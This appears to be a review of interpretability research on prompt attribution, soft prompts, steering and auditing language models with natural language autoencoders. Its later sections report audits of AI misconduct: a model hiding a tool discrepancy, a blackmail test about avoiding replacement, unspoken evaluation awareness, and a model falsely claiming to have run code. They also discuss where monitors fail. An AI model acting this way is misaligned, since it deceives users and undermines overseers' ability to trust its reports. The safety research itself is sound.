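A predictor model reads the conversation and a description of one edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. True cases are edits that moved the rate by 50 points or more, and false cases are edits that moved it by 15 or less. The false cases are plausible because the investigator thought they were worth testing. Some predictors can also call an internal tool up to five times. Each oracle call covers a chosen stretch of text, and each NLA or SAE call covers up to 32 tokens.

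These are the AUROCs on 1,294 edits for Gemma-3-27B:

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE. The tools also did not help on the second main target, Qwen3-8B. More calls, more tokens per call and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings made no difference. Removing the quality filters, which enlarged the Gemma set to 4,433 edits, made no difference either.

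This is close to a test of the ranking step, since a tool that could pick out the effective edits would reduce the number of runs needed. The scores pool edits from many prompts, so they don't show exactly how well a predictor would rank the parts of one prompt. Still, a strong model that reads the prompt and the answers is the baseline that other methods need to beat, and it works on closed models. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test gradient saliency or JoPA against it.

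### Why the descriptions didn't help

The tools usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the resulting behaviour, but the predictor already had access to both. The missing information was the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's output for 479 edits that changed the behaviour, and found a statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only 3 of them (0.6%). Running the NLA on every token raised the figure only to 1.2%, so choosing better tokens wouldn't have solved the problem.

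Weaker hints were common, with at least one appearing for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. Alone, the hints predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a predictor given the conversation. Adding the hints to that predictor raised its AUROC by 0.001.

The NLA's output changed the predictor's answers, mostly towards expecting no effect. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

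In an earlier run, a plausible description misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of xqc as a celebrity. It lowered its probability that changing the setting would stop the behaviour from 0.56 to 0.32.

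In another case, the NLA helped. For a chatbot, Gemma had recommended a model that can't generate text. The predictor had to estimate the probability that a reminder that the chatbot must reply in ordinary language would change the recommendation. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned whether a model can generate text, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

### Asking the model why

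Asking a model why it did something, or reading its reasoning, can miss the part of the prompt that caused the behaviour. In one investigation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 runs, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. After the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30.

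Karvonen and colleagues also planted hints in questions and asked two models whether removing the hint would change their answer. Qwen3-8B said yes almost every time, while the much larger Qwen3.5-397B rarely did. After training on tens of thousands of edits with known results, both models predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 could from reading the conversation. The training didn't seem to draw on special self-knowledge, because Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed.

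### When to look inside

The study gave its predictors read-only access, because changing activations would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. Its results are therefore not evidence against steering or copying activations from one run to another. But anyone who can do either can also edit the prompt, which is a more direct way to find out which part causes the behaviour.

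Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs to predict an edit's effect when they can simply run the edit. For someone fixing a prompt, this is a good reason not to use the internal tools. More importantly, it limits what the study shows about harder cases, since every behaviour in it had a cause that an edit could isolate. Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, makes this point in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. Marks thought the tools could plausibly have helped and takes the result as evidence against their reliability, but had expected them to be most useful where text-based methods struggle.

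The same tools do help in some audits of models that researchers have trained to hide something. In those audits, a concept can stand out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the conversation. When a line in the prompt causes the behaviour, it doesn't stand out in this way because it is already in the text with everything else.

Language models can sometimes guess the cause of a behaviour from a description of it, which weakens another argument for the tools, that they suggest explanations nobody would have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which an NLA had found the cause, including the replies in Russian to English prompts. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. There were only four cases,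 and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the result is a reason to ask a language model for possible causes before setting up an NLA.

Internal tools become worth trying when no clean edit to the prompt can isolate the cause. For example, a model might refrain from causing serious harm because it has recognised a safety test, without saying so in its output. Making the scenario more realistic could test this, but Marks points out that it would be hard to build a convincing test in which a model could kill someone. A reading of the activations may then be one of the few sources of evidence. When such a reading implies a cause, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating it as suggestive and, wherever possible, testing it by changing the prompt or the activations. The investigator should also give the same conversation to a model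 without the tool, to check whether the suspicion was already apparent from the text.

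## Reading trained soft prompts and choosing between prompting and steering

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors placed before a model's input. To train one, a developer freezes the model and adjusts only those vectors by gradient descent. Researchers call this prompt tuning, although people also use the term loosely for rewording a written prompt. A soft prompt contains no words, so an engineer can't debug it by reading it and deleting lines, as they could with a written prompt.

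If $P$ is the sequence of vectors and $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of inputs $x$ with correct outputs $y$, training solves

$$\min_{P}\; -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log p(y \mid P, x)$$

*Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) used soft prompts of 20 vectors with Llama-3.1-8B. Each vector has 4,096 entries, like the model's vector for an ordinary token, so training adjusts 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. That is about 0.001% as many as the model's eight billion parameters.

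A shop whose staff have sorted several hundred customer messages into returns, deliveries and complaints could use them to train a soft prompt to sort new ones. If the model then started filing complaints under returns, the shop would have to inspect the soft prompt's 81,920 numbers, because it contains no written instruction to correct.

### Why the nearest words mislead

Khashabi and colleagues showed in 2022 that the obvious way to read a soft prompt, replacing each vector with the vocabulary token whose vector is closest, can fail badly. They called this problem prompt waywardness. According to the summary in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025), a soft prompt that works well can translate into arbitrary text, or even text that contradicts the task.

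This happens because the training objective rewards correct outputs whether or not the vectors are near relevant words, and many different sets of vectors can produce much the same outputs. Reading the vectors one at a time also misses anything that training has spread across several of them.

### Having the model describe its own prompt

Ramati and colleagues' method, InSPEcT, uses the model itself as the reader:

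1. Run the model on the soft prompt and save the activations at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists a few unrelated tasks in a fixed format, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". End it with one placeholder token for each vector.
3. Run the second prompt, replacing the placeholders' activations at a chosen layer with the saved ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If it treats the soft prompt as another task description, it writes one in the same format.

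The researchers trained 12 soft prompts, with 7 to 56 vectors, for each of five classification tasks. They dropped one task because its soft prompts performed poorly. On the other four, the best descriptions named every class, and the descriptions generally improved as the soft prompts became more accurate.

Ramati and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in soft prompts trained on SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI are misleading clues. "Outside", for example, tends to appear when the second sentence does follow from the first. They asked for descriptions of the features behind each label and counted how often known clue words appeared in them. To measure bias, they compared the model's predictions with the true labels on all the examples containing a clue word. If 65% of the examples with "outside" belong to a class and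 the model assigns 70% to it, the bias is 5 percentage points.

Bias was generally positive when the description contained a clue word and centred on zero when it didn't. The reported p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ probably overstates the evidence, because all the measurements came from repeated checks of ten soft prompts. The researchers also didn't test whether editing a description and converting it back into vectors would change the predictions.

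Measuring the bias required only predictions and labels, so anyone who already suspects the word "outside" can test for the bias without InSPEcT. The tool would be more useful for suggesting clues that nobody had thought of, but this experiment counted words from an existing list.

The descriptions are also unreliable replacements for the soft prompt. With a description that listed "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment" as its written prompt, the model classified 8.4% of news articles correctly, compared with 95% with the soft prompt. Guessing among the four real classes would score about 25%, so the model probably often gave answers that weren't among the labels. A description of a film-review task did better, scoring 75% compared with the soft prompt's 90%.

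### Training a translator

InSPEcT needs a good pair of layers, one to copy from and one to copy into. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 possible pairs, and Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most produce nonsense. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on soft prompts paired with written descriptions of their tasks. On new classification tasks, the fine-tuned copy recovered 80% of the class names, while InSPEcT recovered none with the layer pair that had worked best on the training tasks.

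A second translator handled more varied tasks. Used as written prompts, its translations scored 0.22 for overlap with the correct outputs, about 32% of the soft prompts' 0.70, while InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13%. Much of the remaining gap doesn't come from poor translation, since the original human instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. The soft prompts seem to contain a lot that a task description leaves out, perhaps including the exact form of the expected answers.

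The translator's mistakes are hard to spot because they are fluent. Given a soft prompt for rating film reviews on a five-point scale, it wrote instructions for labelling sentences as "INVITATION", "RETWEET" or "INFO". The descriptions it was trained on covered what each task was but not how to solve it, so there is no particular reason to expect it to mention a shortcut like "outside".

A simpler experiment suggests keeping a soft prompt in the context it was trained in when asking the model to describe it. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained ten vectors to make a small model add or multiply a list of numbers. When asked about the vectors alone, the model gave the generic token nearest to them. It often described the task correctly when a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training.

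Comparing models' outputs can show what a soft prompt does even when its vectors can't be read as words. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) studies one such prompt, made of 256 vectors trained to make a 20-billion-parameter model imitate a version with extra reinforcement learning. The paper compares the models' next-token predictions on the same 600 solutions to maths questions. The soft prompt mainly made the model check intermediate results. Written instructions to do the same didn't reproduce the effect.

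### Splitting a prompt into named concepts

Chen, Li and He (2024), in *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification*, rebuild the soft prompt from concepts with readable names. They replace the matrix of prompt vectors, $P$, with a product:

$$P \approx CQ$$

Each column of $C$ is the vector for one concept, and $Q$ holds the weight of each concept in each prompt vector. GPT-4o writes candidate concepts for every class, and an algorithm picks a varied, representative subset. A text encoder supplies the starting values of $C$. Training then adjusts both matrices to keep the model's predictions accurate and close to those of the original soft prompt.

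The rebuilt prompt was almost as accurate as the original. With one prompt vector in BERT-Large and the full training data, it classified 90.7% of film reviews correctly, compared with 91.0% for the original. Averaged across the full and smaller training sets, the figures were 75.2% and 77.3%.

The concept names are less convincing. Chen and colleagues prove that a suitable $C$ and $Q$ always exist, but when there are at least as many concepts as prompt vectors, $C$ could just contain the prompt vectors themselves. Training also changes the concept vectors, so they may no longer match the text they were named after. For a story about Michael Phelps winning a gold medal, the top concepts included "Live coverage and updates of ongoing sporting events", which describes sports news in general. Because GPT-4o writes the candidate concepts from the class names, the method would probably miss an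 unexpected shortcut.

Chen and colleagues also measured how well the concept weights agreed with those of a separate model. Their GPT-2-Medium results are identical to three decimal places on all three datasets. This looks like a copying error, so the figures can't be used as evidence for the method.

### What a soft prompt can change in attention

The attention formula shows what a soft prompt can do directly. Suppose that, without it, a head in the first layer produces the output $o_t$ at token $t$. With soft-prompt vectors at the start of the input, the output becomes

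$$o'_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,o_t + \lambda_t \sum_i b_{t,i}\,u_i$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the share of attention that goes to the soft prompt, $u_i$ is the value computed from its $i$th vector, and the weights $b_{t,i}$ sum to one. The soft prompt takes attention from all the other tokens in equal proportion. If a head gave 60% of its attention to "14" and 20% to "days", and the soft prompt takes 30% of the total, they get 42% and 14%. The ratio is still three to one.

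So in the first layer, a soft prompt can add information and dilute what was there, but it can't change how much attention a head gives "days" relative to "14". Written prompts have the same limit if the model encodes relative positions, as most current models do. The limit doesn't apply in later layers, because the added information has changed the residual streams from which the model computes its queries and keys. A soft prompt can then redirect attention indirectly, using what the frozen weights can already do.

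With a single prompt vector, the sum has only one term, so the head pushes every token's output towards the same vector, by an amount that depends on the token. Ordinary steering also pushes in one direction but usually adds the same amount at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured how written prompts change activations and found strong effects at some tokens and almost none at others. This variation may be one reason constant steering often works less well than a prompt.

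### How steering compares with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering on 500 concepts taken from the feature labels of public SAEs for Gemma 2. The model had to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, $C$, relevance to the instruction, $I$, and fluency, $F$. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

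$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

with $S = 0$ if any rating is zero. An answer full of bridges that ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

Averaged over two models and two layers in each, prompting scored 0.894. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, which learns its vector from examples, scored 0.543. Adding the difference between average activations scored 0.239, and steering with SAE features scored 0.165. A linear probe detected the concepts with an AUROC of 0.940, but steering along its direction scored 0.098, so a direction that detects a concept well can still work very poorly for steering.

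The SAE result is partly due to poor feature labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features by matching them with the tags on Stack Exchange posts and kept the best matches. On several forums these features steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, though still less well than prompts. Randomly chosen features with their old labels did about as badly as in AxBench, so the gain came from choosing and labelling features better. Jørgensen and Hansen still call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than in production.

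Heyman and Vandeputte then trained steering to imitate prompting. Their method, A-PSR, acts at every layer and sets the strength separately for each token:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and α sets the overall strength. This steering method beat prompting on AxBench, but training it requires a prompt that already produces the behaviour.

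### Side effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and measured 11 side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. The table shows some of the paper's results for Gemma-2-2B beside the AxBench scores. The gains and losses are also on a scale of 0 to 2.

| Method | AxBench, 2B | AxBench, 9B | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
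|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 |
| Difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | – | – | – |

The SAE row has gaps because Yang and colleagues left out methods whose overall gain was below 0.1. A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than a prompt but loses over four times as much relevance. The difference of averages lowers fluency by nearly as much as it raises concept expression. Its fluency loss rose to 0.578 on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, while the prompt's barely changed.

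Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall. On the 9-billion-parameter model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 but worsened the eleven measures by an average of 12% of their range. The conclusion held for over 99% of a million random ways of weighting the measures. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, that share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger, so a team that cares about only one or two side effects should run its own comparison.

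These tests suit prompting because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and a prompt can easily request a concept. The tests also used small models from 2024, but prompting improved sharply from the smaller size to the larger, so there is little reason to expect steering to beat prompting on larger models. Neither benchmark included soft prompts.

Prompting and steering can also work together. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on formatting instructions. Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7% of the time with a prompt alone, 71.9% with the best steering method alone, and 93.1% with a prompt and a simpler, single-layer version of their method, with little change in coherence. For Mistral-7B, the same combination raised compliance from 61.8% to 85.5% but lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5.

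### Choosing a method

If the shop wants shorter replies, it should start by rewriting the prompt, which it can do with any model and undo at once. The main drawback is the extra text in each request. The steering prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) averaged 93 tokens. A soft prompt also takes up one position per vector, so the 256-vector example is longer than a typical steering prompt. Steering adds no tokens, but someone has to choose the strength and check for side effects.

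A soft prompt makes sense for a narrow task with plenty of labelled examples and a clear measure of success. It's a poor choice if an auditor must be able to read the instructions. Steering is worth trying when a prompt falls slightly short of the wanted behaviour, or when the strength of the effect needs to be adjustable.

| Method | Access | Data | Inspection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | Text only | Test questions | Anyone can read it; effects need testing | Extra tokens in each request |
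| Soft prompt | Weights, and software that accepts vectors | Hundreds of labelled examples or more | No reliable reading; test its outputs | Training, plus one position per vector |
| Difference-of-averages vector | Activations during a run | Contrasting examples | One direction, with uncertain side effects | Little computation; tuning the strength |
| A-PSR | Weights and activations | A working prompt and dozens of examples | Shows which tokens it changes most | Training for each behaviour; checking side effects |
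| SAE feature | Activations and a trained SAE | Labelled text to choose the feature | Has a label, which needs testing | Little once the SAE exists; often weak |

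## Carrying out an audit with internal tools

An auditor, unlike someone fixing a prompt, looks for behaviour that the developer never intended and may not have imagined. The auditor can get ideas about where to look from a tool that describes activations in words, but has to test them with experiments.

### The order of work

1. Collect odd transcripts from automated tests, monitoring and complaints. Keep some ordinary ones for comparison, because a reading that turns up equally often in both explains nothing.
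2. Read the activations for hypotheses. Before that, show the same transcripts to a language model without the tool and save its guesses.
3. Test each hypothesis by editing the prompt. If no edit can isolate the cause, change the activations.
4. Search the training data for examples that could have taught the behaviour. Usually only the developer can do this.
5. Write down which hypotheses, tokens and layers went untested.

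The saved guesses make it possible to see what the tool added. If the right cause is already among them, the tool's output may still support it, but the idea didn't come from the tool.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Anthropic now mainly uses natural language autoencoders for the second step. Each autoencoder has two models, a verbalizer that describes an activation in words and a reconstructor that turns the description back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study.

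The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token and a request for a description. The software scales the activation by a fixed factor and puts it in the placeholder's position, and the verbalizer generates four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. Its input includes the description but not the text that the studied model was processing. A learned linear transformation turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

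If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\text{AR}(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

The software first scales every activation to length 1. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, $\bar h$:

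$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the error is 30% as large as it would be from guessing the average.

This loss does not require the description to be readable, and an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut snippets of text off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

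Reinforcement learning then improves both models:

1. The verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor converts each description back, and the software measures the error.
3. An update makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that gave a small error. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps its output close to readable text.
4. The reconstructor takes an ordinary training step towards the original activations.

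The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes much more training than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, this stage raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours.

Generating the descriptions also takes a lot of compute. Each one is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of text. An auditor therefore has to choose which tokens to describe.

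The two models could in principle develop a private code that only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. In early experiments without the warm start, however, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

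### Invented details

NLA descriptions regularly include things that aren't in the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, a language-model judge found support in the text for 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about specific details.

True claims were also more likely than false ones to appear in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Auditors at Anthropic therefore look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and check any claims about the prompt against the prompt. Deleting a true claim from a description usually makes the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one does, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

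These rules come from claims about the input text, which a reader can check. They may work less well for claims about the model's reasoning, where there is no known correct answer to compare against. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and can lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that separates how well an NLA reconstructs activations from whether its explanations are true. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one with normal warm-start summaries and one with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

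| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well, even though over 99% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the final token correctly. An NLA trained only on the last paragraph of each summary, which describes that token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

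Reinforcement learning removed irrelevant material. When the researchers ended every summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared from the descriptions within 100 rounds. But reinforcement learning didn't correct false statements related to the text, and it made the normal NLA less accurate.

The model was small and old, and the researchers used a fifth of the documents in the configuration they started from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training on their larger models, so the decline may not carry over to them. The more general objection still applies, because the Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of only 0.61 but made far more accurate claims than either Qwen NLA. An auditor therefore can't use FVE to decide how far to trust a description.

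Auditors also need to discount the tone of the descriptions. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that the warm start teaches the verbalizer Opus 4.5's idea of how a model's thinking would sound. A first-person sentence may therefore convey something real about an activation without being a transcript of inner speech.

Adding a fact-checking reward may reduce invented claims. In *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, this made the descriptions for one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, more truthful without changing the reconstructed activations much. The reward checks only for exact matches with the text, so it can't verify claims about reasoning.

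### Russian replies to English prompts

Replacing the word "vodka", which looked like an obvious trigger, didn't stop Claude Opus 4.6 from replying in Russian. The NLA's descriptions also referred to Russian before that word appeared.

To check whether this reading was a coincidence, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the NLA's descriptions of five transcripts for the names of languages. In these transcripts the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not mentioning foreign languages at random.

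The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of another language based on very little evidence. Training on translated prompts paired with untranslated replies would teach a model to look for traces of the original language, so the researchers suspected that the training data contained such pairs, and they later found them.

The case is persuasive because the pieces of evidence are independent. The word edit uses only text, and the faulty examples exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. A stricter test would be to retrain the model without those examples and see whether the switching stops. The NLA's contribution is harder to judge, because this was one of the four causes that language models in Karvonen and colleagues' test had guessed from a description.

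### A tool result that the model ignored

In another odd transcript, from automated testing, a user gave Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to run code to solve it. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its system prompt told it to report results accurately.

At least two explanations fit the transcript equally well. The model might have worked out the answer itself and relied on that, or it might have tried to mislead the user about what the tool returned.

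The NLA's descriptions favoured the simpler explanation. They indicated that the model had calculated 491 before calling the tool and went back to that value when it answered. References to deception appeared at the token where the model answered, but not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the mismatch without having planned to deceive.

They checked the first part with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the model attended more strongly to the earlier calculation.

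The graph supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test the claim about intent. That claim rests on the absence of deception in the earlier descriptions, and the tool that produced them can miss things, so it can't show that there was no deception. A text-only experiment would also help test where 491 came from. If the model relies on its own calculation, it should report the tool's result when given a problem too hard to solve without code.

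### Testing a reading by rewriting it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the model's activations to test what the NLA had suggested, which was not done in either of the previous cases. In their artificial setting, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number.

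According to the NLA's descriptions of the last character of the formula, even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions and used the difference to steer the model at that character, as they had with the rabbit couplet. Odd answers became more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so it can't have worked merely by promoting a word in the output, a possible objection to the couplet experiment.

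Removing the system prompt had already shown, with little effort, that the formula caused the behaviour. The intervention adds evidence about how it did so, by linking the model's choice to its representation of the reward. This evidence is fragile, because the share of even answers depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the computation, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public API.

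### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they are being tested, and anyone with the transcript can count these mentions. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

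To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each one. A grader model classified the NLA's description of each token by whether it referred to a test. A transcript counted as aware if at least one description did. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader model's labels matched theirs 97% of the time.

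The measure was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Using the same measure, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in ordinary Claude.ai use.

The 5% threshold is close to the noise level. The measure flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. The results for SWE-bench and destructive coding are clearer than a result just over 5% would be.

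The researchers had no direct way to verify what the model represented about its situation, so they made three changes that should alter that representation and checked whether the measure changed accordingly.

| Change | Result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare tests with real use | Higher on many tests than in real use | Tests and real requests differ in subject and format |
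| Steer towards or away from "this is a test" | Rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations | The NLA may be reading the added vector |
| Rewrite test prompts to look more realistic | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise | The rewrite removes the look of an exam |

The explanations in the last column differ, so no single one accounts for all three results. Together, the tests are good evidence that the measure tracks something related to evaluation awareness, but weaker evidence that it tracks a belief. The grader counted "consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, yet a model could recognise a familiar kind of problem without representing that anyone is testing it.

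### Why 26% is not a probability

The measure isn't calibrated, meaning that its percentages don't correspond to how often the model takes a situation to be a test, or how strongly. One reason is the rule that a single positive description is enough. If each description had an independent chance $q$ of being positive, the share of transcripts counted as aware after reading $n$ tokens would be

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

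If $q$ is 0.5%, an auditor who reads 50 tokens per transcript would flag 22% of transcripts, and one who reads 100 would flag 39%, even though the model is the same. These figures assume that descriptions are independent. Real ones aren't, but the share of transcripts flagged still depends on how many descriptions the auditor reads.

The measure also misses clear cases. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model stated it outright. Those statements were a small part of very long responses, so a random sample of 50 tokens usually missed them. More worryingly, the descriptions of tokens right beside an open statement of suspicion showed no awareness either. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model believed a test was real.

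Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. They acknowledge that a black-box method, such as asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, might work. They prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, and because a deceptive model might lie. Both arguments are reasonable, but a direct comparison that also included probes trained to detect evaluation awareness would be better evidence.

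### System cards in the second half of 2026

A system card is a developer's published report on the testing of a new model. In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model internally represented some of its reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. By late summer, NLAs were part of a largely automated routine.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the routine. The company had also used it for Claude Opus 5 in July. A Claude model with access to an NLA reads a transcript and looks for places where the activations differ from what the model wrote. Claude then groups the findings into patterns for people to review. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning.

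The card lists ten patterns. In some transcripts, the model left out a caveat that it represented as important. In others, it represented the user as having approved an action when the user hadn't. Sometimes it seemed to have settled on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code in that conversation. A reviewer could have caught this false claim from the transcript alone. The NLA also described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". If that's right, the model was being dishonest rather than confused about what had happened, and the two faults may need different training to fix.

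These findings are leads for further investigation. The investigator was looking for discrepancies in transcripts that were already suspicious, so the list can't show how common any pattern is, and the card gives no counts. The card also reports no interventions to test the two readings it illustrates.

The card for Mythos 5.2, published in November, does give rates. A judge uses the investigator's findings to score each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the 26% on SWE-bench, because that measure needed only one description that mentioned a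 test. If each model had a separately trained NLA, some of the rise could come from differences between the NLAs.

The main objection from cheema is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap because a judge who connects a reading to a choice is still interpreting text, and the model might have made the same choice without the awareness.

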